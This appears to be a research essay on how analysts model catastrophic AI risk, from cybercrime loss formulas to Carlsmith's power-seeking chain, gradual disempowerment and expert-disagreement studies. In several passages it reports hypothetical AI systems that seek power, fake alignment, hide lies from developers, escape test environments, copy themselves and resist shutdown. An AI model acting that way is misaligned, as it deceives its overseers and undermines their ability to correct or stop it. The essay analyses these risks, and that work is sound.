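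A plainer assumption of independence concerns the number of attackers and their chance of success. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more criminals will probably try an attack that works more often, and that their model does not represent this. In the invented example, with 20 attempts per group and 200,000 dollars per success, suppose there are equally likely to be 50 groups that succeed 2.5% of the time or 150 groups that succeed 7.5% of the time. The averages are still 100 groups and 5%, and multiplying them through gives a loss of 20 million dollars. But the losses in the two cases are 5 million and 45 million, which average 25 million. The simulation captures some of this effect because it takes all the factors from the same expert and at the same level of AI capability, so an expert who expects both many attackers and a high chance of success raises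 both at once. Within one expert's ranges, however, it draws the two factors separately.

Another structural entry works like the flood warnings. The models assume that criminals can use the full abilities of the AI system, although companies build in safeguards against misuse. Murray and colleagues left safeguards out because people still regularly get around them, but suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets full access. The present formula is equivalent to one that includes this factor and fixes it at 100%. If only half of the criminals got full access and the others carried on as before, the invented total with AI would be about 37.5 million dollars instead of 55 million. Adding the factor would move the uncertainty about safeguards from model structure to parameters.

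The nature of the uncertainty matters most for the outcome. The simulated distribution shows how unsure the experts are about the average damage per year, not how much the damage varies from year to year. The town behind the dyke has an expected damage of 5 million euros a year, but in any given year it loses either nothing or about 500 million. Damage from ransomware on small businesses is more regular. Damage from attacks on power stations or water supplies probably is not, and an official planning for a bad year would need a different calculation. Murray and colleagues make a similar point about rare disasters, which they would prefer to model separately.

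### What the modeller should study next

All of the reported spread comes from the experts' ranges for the parameters, so the parameters are the obvious place to begin. Murray and colleagues calculated how much each of the four factors contributed to the uncertainty of the total, and no factor stood out, so knowing one of them exactly would still leave most of the uncertainty. The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. That is a reason to look at the quantities first, although the difference is partly because a probability cannot go above 100%.

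The classification is more useful for deciding what kind of study would help. To estimate the number of attackers and the damage they do, modellers need better crime records, which are hard to get because criminals do not publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. To estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, researchers can run trials in which some people attempt a task with an AI system and others without one. Such trials are expensive and cannot reproduce an operation by a state's best hackers, but they could replace some of the guesses about individual steps.

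Neither kind of study would settle whether criminals join in when the odds improve or how defenders respond. The simulation never varies its assumptions about either, so the reported ranges are probably too narrow. Walker and colleagues warned of this problem when analysts report only statistical uncertainty. The modeller could explore these assumptions by writing a few versions of the formula and comparing the results. This would take far less work than another round of interviews with nine experts, unless the new versions needed many new estimates. If the defences a government might pay for ranked the same in every version, the government could perhaps accept the uncertainty about structure.

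Locating uncertainty can also prevent a wrong conclusion. In two of the nine scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the AI systems of 2025 appeared to lower the risk. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The simulated experts argued that such tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which would be a real effect. They also gave much narrower ranges than the original estimates without AI. Some of the original ranges had a long tail of high values, and cutting off the tail lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. At least part of the apparent drop therefore comes from how the simulated experts estimated the parameters, so it doesn't show that AI makes espionage safer.

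The context entries differ from the others because they limit what the result can support. Nine narrow scenarios do not add up to the total risk of cybercrime. Murray and colleagues say that they often had to narrow a scenario to make it accurate enough, and that someone deciding whether to release an AI system would want to know the total.

### How agreement varies by risk

Even for cybercrime, researchers only partly agree on how to model the risk. Jackson and colleagues compare the nine models with a Bayesian network proposed by an overlapping group that includes Jackson. The network is meant to show whether a risk has crossed a threshold that should trigger action, such as pausing the release of an AI system. It contains variables for defences, which the nine models lack. Someone unsure how well defenders will adapt would therefore classify that uncertainty under model structure for the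 nine models, but mostly under parameters for the network. Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) take another approach, measuring how much AI reduces the attacker's cost at each step rather than how much it raises the chance of success.

These modellers can still all describe an attack as a series of steps that ends in a loss. They have catalogues of the steps and can consult records of actual crimes, however incomplete. An outsider can therefore find fault with a particular number. Murray and colleagues tested this by sending a reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This was only one reviewer, and experts who receive a finished model may accept its structure too easily, but the result does show that the parameters were meaningful to someone who had not built the model.

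Modellers have less to work with for biological weapons, which have no public catalogue equivalent to MITRE ATT&CK for cyberattacks. But the absence of attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on how frequent they can have been without AI, and modellers can check their estimates against that limit.

Loss of control is the hardest case. Jackson and colleagues found no shared catalogue of steps for it either, and Ziosi and colleagues note that there are no relevant historical data. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control, but they have tested it thoroughly only on cybercrime and acknowledge that loss of control has no baseline without AI. The first factor in their formula is a count of attackers, so in a scenario without criminals the analyst has to decide what to count instead, which might be AI systems, the tasks people give them or the hours they run. Each choice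 leads to a different model with different parameters.

Some models of AI risk do exist. Touzet and colleagues describe Barrett and Baum's 2017 fault tree, which sets out the main ways an AI system far more capable than humans could cause a catastrophe, without putting numbers on them. An analyst could use this tree to classify uncertainties by location. But others have not adopted it as the standard model, so someone who expects the catastrophe to happen differently would have no reason to accept its categories.

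## What do people who disagree about catastrophic AI risk disagree about?

People in the AI industry often sum up their fears in a single number, p(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the figure at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks who thinks it is effectively zero.

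Two engineers who share a model could give very different risk figures for the town behind the dyke because they disagree about the yearly chance of a breach. But if one is thinking of floods and the other worries that the town is slowly sinking, comparing their figures tells us very little. The AI debate has at least four competing argument structures (ways of joining premises to support a conclusion).

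### A chain of six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives an unusually explicit version of the worry. Carlsmith, then an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, asked how likely it is that by 2070 humans will permanently lose power to AI systems that seek it against our wishes. This would be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith defines loosely as an event that drastically reduces how well human civilisation could realistically turn out. Extinction would qualify, and so might a future in which people survive but have no say in what happens.

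The argument concerns AI systems that Carlsmith calls APS, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand reasonably well what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier premises are true.

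| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
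| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives reasons for each number. The 20% doubt about incentives comes mainly from the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems will do most of the work. Carlsmith found the third premise hardest to judge, partly because it depends on how often a flawed system would look good enough to deploy. Such a system might pretend to be safe, but developers will be watching for that. Carlsmith also expects smaller accidents to give people a chance to react before anything causes a trillion dollars of damage. A trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so even that much damage would fall far short of ending human power.

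The result is imprecise. It ranged from about 1% to about 40% with low and high values for the premises, and Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood and on which considerations came to mind. By May 2022 it had risen to more than 10%. Carlsmith also calls the product a lower bound, because a catastrophe can happen even if a premise is false, for example if someone builds such a system out of scientific curiosity despite little incentive to do so. But the model's boundary is still narrow, because it leaves out AI that gives too much power to the wrong people and disasters in which no AI system seeks power.

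### Does a long chain understate the risk?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group very worried about advanced AI, thought Carlsmith's 5% estimate was much too low. Part of his objection in Soares (2021), *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, is to the form of the argument. People who want to seem reasonable avoid extreme probabilities, so they assign about 50% to a premise they are unsure of. Multiplying six premises at 50% gives 1.6%, whereas multiplying three gives 12.5%. Splitting the same story into more premises can therefore lower the final estimate.

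People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so even someone trying to estimate conditional probabilities may end up multiplying averages, as in the example of the two-step fraud. Suppose there is an even chance that the worried researchers understand AI well, and that each of three premises is 90% likely if they do and 30% likely if they don't. Each premise is 60% likely on average, and multiplying the averages gives 22%. The correct answer is 38%, because each premise that comes true is evidence that the researchers understand AI well, so the conditional probabilities should be 60%, then 75%, then 84%.

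Soares also argues that survival, like catastrophe, can be made to depend on several conditions all being met. In Carlsmith's argument, a catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, and every other outcome counts as survival. Soares instead suggests that for humanity to survive until 2070, we might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture that takes the problem seriously. Someone who cautiously gives these 50%, 75% and 60% arrives at a 22.5% chance of survival. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* raises a similar concern, that Carlsmith frames the task as avoiding a catastrophe when the real task is to reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that Carlsmith requires all of several conditions for a catastrophe, while for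 Soares any one of several is enough. In a fault tree, the first would be an "and" and the second an "or".

Carlsmith had expected some of this criticism. The report's appendix has a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also gives about 5%, though Carlsmith admits that long familiarity with the six premises could have influenced these numbers. Carlsmith's main reply is that some claims do need many things to be true. If somebody predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, you should break the prediction into parts and multiply their probabilities. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith adds that leaving a claim whole can hide how much it requires. Soares agreed that some claims need many things to be true, but thought Carlsmith had misjudged which side of the question this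 applied to.

Carlsmith also doubted that survival needs all three of Soares's conditions, since people might solve an easy problem in less than 20 years or with a mediocre research culture. If humanity has a 30% chance of surviving when at least one condition isn't met, the overall chance of survival rises from 22.5% to about 46%.

There is some evidence about how much the number of steps changes the estimate. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put Carlsmith's premises to superforecasters, people with very good records in forecasting competitions. Their median answers were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to 0.2%. When they estimated the overall probability directly, they gave 1%, five times as much. Part of that difference may come from multiplying medians, but its direction fits the objection. Soares's estimate was also lower with more steps. He got 77% from three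 premises at 85%, 95% and 95%, and 69% from quick guesses for all six. Both differences are much smaller than the one between 1% and 77%, so the number of steps is not what mainly divides the superforecasters from Soares.

The superforecasters gave the first three premises together a probability of 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, but they gave the last three together only 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%. They thought people would probably build dangerous systems and then bring them under control. They also gave only 40% to the premise that a permanent loss of power would be an existential catastrophe, where Carlsmith gave 95%. Better knowledge of AI would do little to resolve this last disagreement, because it is largely about what makes a future good.

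Sceptics use the number of steps in the opposite way. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, record the argument that AI becomes an existential risk only if many conditions hold, so the failure of any one of them would prevent it. They reply that AI already does harm, that the danger grows as systems improve, and that even a harmless system could cause a disaster if misused. They classify sceptical arguments by the kind of mistake involved, so they are not neutral. Their reply also doesn't really defend the chain of conditions, because misuse is not part of that chain but another route to disaster, which gives the risk a different structure.

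### Harm without a decisive event

Other writers expect no moment at which AI systems take over. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive AI risks, in which one overwhelming event causes the catastrophe, from accumulative ones. In the accumulative case, many smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems and loss of trust weaken a society's institutions. A shock that the society would once have survived then causes it to collapse.

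In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a related process, which they called gradual disempowerment, that could happen without any AI system planning it or deceiving anyone. They start from the premise that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they depended on people to function. A government funded by taxes on workers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI systems do most of the work, that reason weakens. People then have less influence to resist further losses, and losing influence in the economy can speed up its loss in politics.

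A gradual loss of human influence is hard to write as a chain of premises. Suppose people's share of influence over their institutions shrinks by 3% a year. It falls by half in 23 years and by nine tenths in 76, but no year looks different from the one before, so there is no event to give a probability to. The analyst has to estimate rates and how trends reinforce each other. The boundary of the analysis is also much wider than Carlsmith's, since it includes the whole economy and the state.

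The two structures can both be right. Carlsmith excludes catastrophes that don't involve misaligned power-seeking, so a person could consistently assign a probability of 1% to Carlsmith's chain and 30% to gradual disempowerment. That person would look like a sceptic in a survey about the first and a pessimist in a survey about the second.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that we should think of AI as a normal technology, like electricity or the internet, which does not mean that it will change little. They distinguish developing new methods from turning them into useful products, and products from their adoption by firms and public services. In their view, adoption takes a long time, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations must change how they work and regulators and insurers influence how AI is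 used. They conclude that people can stay in control, though it will take effort.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Carlsmith about more than the probability of one of his premises. Carlsmith starts from the abilities of an AI system and asks what it would do with them. Narayanan and Kapoor think the limits on what a system can do lie largely in the world around it, so a more intelligent system does not automatically have more power. They worry about accidents, misuse, inequality and concentrated power, and their evidence is the history of earlier technologies.

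Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, reconstruct LeCun's similar argument for optimism from an interview. LeCun expects people's own AI assistants to filter out attempts by other AI systems to manipulate them, as a spam filter does with spam. He also expects breakthroughs to spread quickly through the industry, so that no one keeps a decisive lead. He says that people have found countermeasures to new technologies throughout history. This kind of argument treats defenders as part of the system from the start, whereas Carlsmith's chain includes them mostly as a reason to lower a percentage.

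### Estimates from past cases

A forecaster can also estimate a risk without tracing how the disaster would happen. The forecaster chooses past cases that resemble the present one, called a reference class, and works out what share of them ended badly, which is the base rate. The forecaster then adjusts that rate for anything unusual about the present case.

Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries, without dying out. A common rule estimates the chance of something that has happened k times in n trials as (k + 1) / (n + 2), which gives a 1 in 3,002 chance of extinction per century, or about 0.03%. But none of those centuries had advanced AI, so another forecaster might prefer to count species that encountered a more intelligent one. If six out of ten such species had died out, the same rule would give 7 in 12, or 58%. The two forecasters use the same rule and may well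 agree on every historical fact, but their estimates differ by a factor of more than 1,500 because they chose different reference classes.

Arguments over reference classes are therefore about which resemblances matter. Carlsmith finds the comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on people, "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to mice. They also did nothing to steer human evolution, while people can control much of how they build AI. But Carlsmith is also drawn to an opposing reference class, detailed visions of the future, which generally turn out to be wrong.

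Set side by side, the four structures have little in common:

| | Boundary of the system | Main variables | Outcome | Form of inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of premises | Power-seeking AI systems and the people who build, deploy and correct them | Feasibility, incentives, difficulty of alignment, damage, human response | Existential catastrophe by 2070 | Multiplying conditional probabilities |
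| Gradual harm | Economy, state and culture, with AI in all of them | Reliance on human work, trust, strength of institutions | Collapse, or a lasting loss of human influence | Following trends that reinforce each other |
| Normal technology | AI together with the firms, laws and users around it | Speed of adoption, safeguards, defences | Accidents, misuse and social harm | Analogy with earlier technologies, reasoning about bottlenecks |
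| Past cases | The chosen class of cases | Number of cases, number that ended badly | Whatever the forecaster counts as a bad ending | Counting and adjusting |

Only the chain and the past cases lead directly to a probability. People who think in terms of gradual harm or normal technology can still give a figure if an interviewer asks, but it does not come from their argument. Their figures therefore look comparable to those from the chain or the past cases but are not.

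### An eight-week search for cruxes

The Forecasting Research Institute has made the most thorough attempt to find out what drives the disagreement. In a tournament it ran in 2022, AI experts thought extinction from AI this century much more likely than superforecasters did, and neither group persuaded the other much. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the follow-up, which recruited 11 "concerned" participants, all domain experts, and 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

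Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Over the project, the median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. The discussion explained little of even this small movement, as many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments made during the project. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding alone does not explain the disagreement.

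Participants also had to look for cruxes, meaning questions that would be resolved, usually by 2030, and whose answers would change their minds the most. Suppose a concerned participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, and an event with a 20% chance of happening would lower that estimate to about 6% if it happened and raise it to about 30% if it did not. By the researchers' measure, the question of whether the event will happen is 5–10% as informative as an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will occur. For at least half of each group, the best question was about that informative or more so.

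A question can be informative for one side without bringing the two sides closer together. One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics put little trust in theoretical arguments but would take a real demonstration seriously, and the concerned would relax a little if years went by without one. Yet for the pair of participants the researchers used as typical, the expected effect of the answer was to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2, or about 5%.

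The study cannot settle what accounts for the other 95%, but there are at least three possible explanations. One is that the questions may have been badly chosen. Most had to be answerable by 2030, while the disagreement was about the whole century. The researchers say they know of no earlier work on AI with which to compare the size of their effects, and they invite readers to come up with better cruxes.

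The participants may also have started from different prior probabilities, in which case even complete agreement about the evidence would not close the gap. If one person begins at 25% and another at 0.1%, and both see something they agree is five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not, the first moves to 62.5% and the second to 0.5%. The gap between them grows from about 25 percentage points to 62. A crux can therefore look like a failure when measured in percentage points, even when both people respond to it sensibly.

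The two groups may instead have been using different structures, as several of the study's findings suggest. The concerned group's best cruxes were about alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and displays of harmful power-seeking. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, so rapid human extinction was unlikely. The concerned started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. They were also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics tended to think were of little use for forecasting. Events before 2030 are unlikely to settle this last disagreement, over which forms of argument to rely on.

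Some of the disagreement in the study does not look structural. The two groups gave almost the same probability that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks by 2100 (88% for the concerned, 90% for the sceptics). They differed about how long it would take AI to far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would remain to kill every human, and how well society would respond. People who shared Carlsmith's structure could express most of these disagreements as percentages and argue about them one at a time.

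The choice of outcome made the biggest difference. The study counted an event as an existential catastrophe only if humanity went extinct or collapsed so badly that, for a million years, the population stayed below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. Carlsmith would count a prosperous humanity with no control over its future as a catastrophe, but this study would not. The researchers then asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and a severe fall in well-being. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptical group's was 30%, whereas on the original question the concerned median had been more than 160 times the sceptical one.

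This is not really agreement, because the concerned group put most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs over the millennium. The median date by which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Still, many sceptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high, and one said that sceptics see 1% as a high risk.

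The study's design limits how far these results generalize. It had only 22 participants, and the researchers picked them because they disagreed strongly. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism movement suggested the concerned experts. For both groups, a highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds, which could mean that they trust their peers' judgement or simply go along with them.

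According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that the superforecasters had underestimated the pace of AI progress, giving a probability of only 9.7% to benchmark results that then happened. But the 2023 project had found that progress in many AI capabilities was not a strong crux, so a sceptic could be badly wrong about test scores without having much reason to change a forecast of extinction.

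The institute has since set up a standing panel of experts called LEAP. In 2025 the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030 and asked respondents what share of the panel would eventually pick each description as the best match. The answers are forecasts of other experts' opinions, which are a little different from probabilities of the scenarios. Because the question fixes the three scenarios, respondents who expect less progress than the slow one describes, or who think the three leave out what matters, cannot say so in their answers.

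### Clusters of belief

Surveys can reach many people, but they usually collect estimates without the reasoning behind them. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of four groups conducted in 2012 and 2013. Respondents were asked to suppose that AI able to do most human jobs would exist one day, and to divide 100% among five long-run effects ranging from "extremely good" to existential catastrophe. Participants in two conferences where the discussion was more theoretical gave catastrophe 18% and 24% on average, while members of a Greek AI association gave it 6% and a group of the most cited AI researchers gave it 8%. Respondents did not have to explain how the catastrophe would happen, so we can't tell whether the groups imagined the same one. Only 10% of the Greek association and 29% of the most cited researchers replied.

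Field asked about the beliefs behind estimates of catastrophic risk. The survey went to 1,090 people who had either a year of postgraduate work in machine learning or a published paper, and 111 answered. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field found that the answers tended to cluster into two views. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to say that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. In the other view, AI is an uncontrollable agent, more like a species than software, and sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

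These views look more like different model structures than different numbers in the same model. An analyst who regards AI as an agent can hardly leave out a variable for the system's goals, which an analyst who regards it as a tool does not need. But the clusters are statistical tendencies. Field linked two beliefs when their correlation was at least 0.25, and at 0.25 one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many respondents must therefore have held a mixture of the two views.

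The average ratings by profession add something that the clusters hide:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI systems | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Future AI systems will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn AI systems off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Others overstate the catastrophic risks | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

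The professions hardly differ about whether AI systems will try to preserve themselves, but they differ much more about whether people could stop those systems. The superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises likewise accepted the early steps and doubted the later ones. This looks like a disagreement about how well the rest of the world would respond. Two people could use the same model structure and still disagree about this, if the structure included the response.

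Field emphasises differences in knowledge. In the survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such ideas, and Field concludes that better explanation could help. That is possible, but familiarity may be a result of concern, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The sceptics in the institute's project learned the arguments thoroughly and barely changed their views. Safety researchers also made up only about a tenth of the survey sample, and most of them came from the fellowship where Field was working. Even so, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

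### Causes, forecasts and values

Koçak and colleagues tried to measure what kind of premise people disagree about. They used AI models to extract guests' arguments about AI from every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview series, from 2018 to March 2026. The models then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and marked where the two contradicted each other. The researchers call a contradiction a root disagreement if it doesn't depend on another disagreement. On existential risk, the conclusions contradicted each other in 7,526 of 9,182 pairs. About 40% of the root disagreements concerned causes, 26% forecasts, 19% facts about the present, and 11% values, which leaves about 4% for definitions.

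Taken at face value, these figures mean that disagreements about causes, which are roughly what a model's structure describes, matter most, and that disagreements about values matter fairly little. The comparison between LeCun and Yampolskiy illustrates the categories. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They differ about whether AI capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, which is a question of forecasting, and about whether many good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, which is a question about causes. They also differ about whether the historical record of countermeasures applies to a disaster that nobody survives, which is a dispute over a reference class. If they agreed on whether capabilities will arrive gradually, four further disagreements would disappear.

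A disagreement about a cause is not always structural, however. Two people can agree that defenders slow attackers down and differ only about how much, which is a matter of numbers. The method also records a disagreement only when both arguments make incompatible claims about the same proposition, so it can miss cases where one speaker leaves out something the other considers essential, such as the slow erosion of institutions. It is therefore likely to undercount differences in what people include, which are among the most structural differences. The guests of one podcast are also an odd sample of experts. Human reviewers found almost no fault with 200 of the extracted arguments, but that check did not cover the later sorting into causes, forecasts and values.

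The researchers also grouped each side's arguments by mechanism. They sum up the divide as emergence versus design. Pessimists tend to see AI as a process whose abilities and failures nobody can fully foresee, while optimists see it as an artefact that its makers can anticipate and control. But neither camp shares a single model. The AI models found 70 separate mechanisms in the debate on existential risk, 38 on one side and 32 on the other. One of the main pessimistic mechanisms, in which a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that have no place for humans, appeared in only 14 arguments by 12 speakers, although there were 106 pessimistic conclusions in all. Two people who both say that AI will probably end in catastrophe may therefore expect quite different catastrophes.

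## What happens when such a dispute is put into the uncertainty matrix?

Experts disagree about whether developers will find and correct dangerously misaligned AI systems before the harm becomes large. An analyst recording this dispute in the uncertainty matrix has to choose a row for it, and the right row depends on which of the four argument structures the analyst starts from. The people who made those arguments did not classify their uncertainties by location, so the placements below are an interpretation based on the definitions of Walker and colleagues. Other analysts might place some entries differently.

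### One dispute in four structures

In Carlsmith's chain of premises, the dispute is about the 65% chance that misaligned systems do over a trillion dollars of damage and the 40% chance that this grows into a permanent loss of human power. Carlsmith expects "warning shots", in which people catch weaker systems lying or trying to break out of a test environment. Serious accidents could lead to recalls, new laws or international bans. People have held back from technologies before, including human cloning.

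But Carlsmith doubts that warnings will always be enough. If developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems are also better at predicting what people will notice, so warnings could become rarer as the danger grows. Some developers may carry on despite warnings because they see less risk or more profit. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, which is still getting worse even though the greenhouse effect was first calculated in 1896.

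Someone who trusts the warnings can lower the two numbers. With the superforecasters' 25% and 5%, and Carlsmith's figures for everything else, the chance of catastrophe falls from 5.1% to about 0.25%. Someone more worried might choose 90% and 80%, which gives 14%. They all use the same formula, so their uncertainty is about parameters.

The dispute matters much less in the gradual accounts. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, because a society can drift away from people's interests while every system in it follows its instructions. If a thousand companies each asked an AI system to cut costs, and the systems did so by replacing staff, no developer would find a fault to correct, but people would still lose income and influence. Whether developers are good at finding faults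 is then either outside the boundary of the analysis, which makes it a context uncertainty, or a minor factor inside it.

Kulveit and colleagues also use the word "alignment" for how well economies and states give people what they want. An analyst could therefore reword the dispute as whether people will notice and correct drift in their institutions. That question is central to the gradual argument. They doubt that one institution can easily correct another. If a state shares out the wealth that AI produces, for example, people come to depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. But the reworded dispute is a different one, because citizens and governments would have to do the correcting instead of AI developers.

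In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor answer the original question by describing how organisations adopt technology. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal, its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. They argue that a system has to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. They treat a system that only pretends to be aligned as an engineering problem and expect AI to help people detect the pretence.

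In this view, correction is part of the normal conditions under which people deploy AI. Walker and colleagues put uncertainty about the economic, political and social situation around a problem under context, so doubt about whether organisations behave this way belongs there. An analyst could also argue for putting it under model structure, since firms and regulators are inside the boundary of this argument.

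A forecaster who counts past cases can't represent the dispute in the calculation, because the rule (k + 1) / (n + 2) uses only the number of cases, n, and the number that ended badly, k. Two forecasters could disagree completely about AI developers and still get the same answer from the same reference class. They could switch to another class, such as technologies whose makers had time to fix early faults, or adjust the result afterwards, but the rule doesn't determine either choice.

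| Argument structure | Where the dispute goes | What the doubt is about |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of premises | Parameters | The 65% for large damage and the 40% for permanent loss of power |
| Gradual harm | Context, or a minor entry | Whether faults in individual AI systems belong in the analysis |
| Normal technology | Context, or arguably model structure | Whether organisations test systems properly before trusting them |
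| Past cases | Nowhere | Nothing in the formula corresponds to it |

Flood analysts can move a doubt between rows by rewriting a formula, because the plain formula for the town behind the dyke is the warning formula with one value fixed at zero. The four arguments about AI are not related in this way. Setting one of Carlsmith's premises to 0% or 100% does not turn the chain into an account of gradual harm or a count of past cases, so an analyst can't convert the entry under parameters into the entry under context.

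### Three more disputes

The same exercise gives quite different results for three other disputes:

| Dispute | Chain of premises | Gradual harm | Normal technology | Past cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When a given AI capability will arrive | Inputs | Inputs | Inputs | Nowhere |
| Whether catastrophe is one event or a drift | Context | Model structure | Context | Context |
| Whether a chain of conditional premises is a sound form of argument | Nowhere | Nowhere | Nowhere | Nowhere |

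The date at which AI reaches some level of ability comes from outside each argument. Carlsmith's 65% for the premise that the relevant systems become feasible by 2070 rests on forecasts that the 2021 report does not discuss, and Carlsmith encourages readers to substitute their own. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects advanced AI in two to ten years, according to its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. A reader who agrees could raise the 65% to nearly 100%, which would raise Carlsmith's final figure from 5.1% to 7.9%. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual accounts, points out that they take continued progress as given. Narayanan and Kapoor treat new capabilities as coming from outside, with effects that depend on how quickly organisations adopt them.

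An analyst who changes this input may also have to reconsider other entries. Carlsmith notes that if AI improves very rapidly, people have less time to learn from warning shots, so a reader who expects rapid progress also has reason to raise the 65% and 40% estimates for damage and loss of power. The AI Futures Project also rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. This disagreement is about how capability leads to effects, so it belongs under model structure.

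People can agree about the economy and still disagree about the danger. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from May 2026, replies to a writer who thinks the economic figures so far fit a normal technology but fears that AI will quickly become dangerous in many new areas.

The dispute over whether catastrophe would be one event or a gradual drift belongs in several locations of the matrix. Carlsmith's chain of premises does not require a sudden takeover, since many systems could cause the damage together. But it does require AI systems that seek power, so it excludes a drift without power-seeking. Doubt about whether to include such a drift is context uncertainty.

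People who expect gradual harm differ on how the process ends. Kasirzadeh's account needs a final shock, but the account by Kulveit and colleagues does not. In one version they describe, people's incomes hold up while they lose their say over the economy, so the harm might not appear in the usual statistics. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as having no single defining event, but also as lasting until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. Its flowchart runs from capable AI, through widespread use and lost jobs, to people who cannot afford basic needs. Whether to add a shock at the end of that flowchart is a question of model structure.

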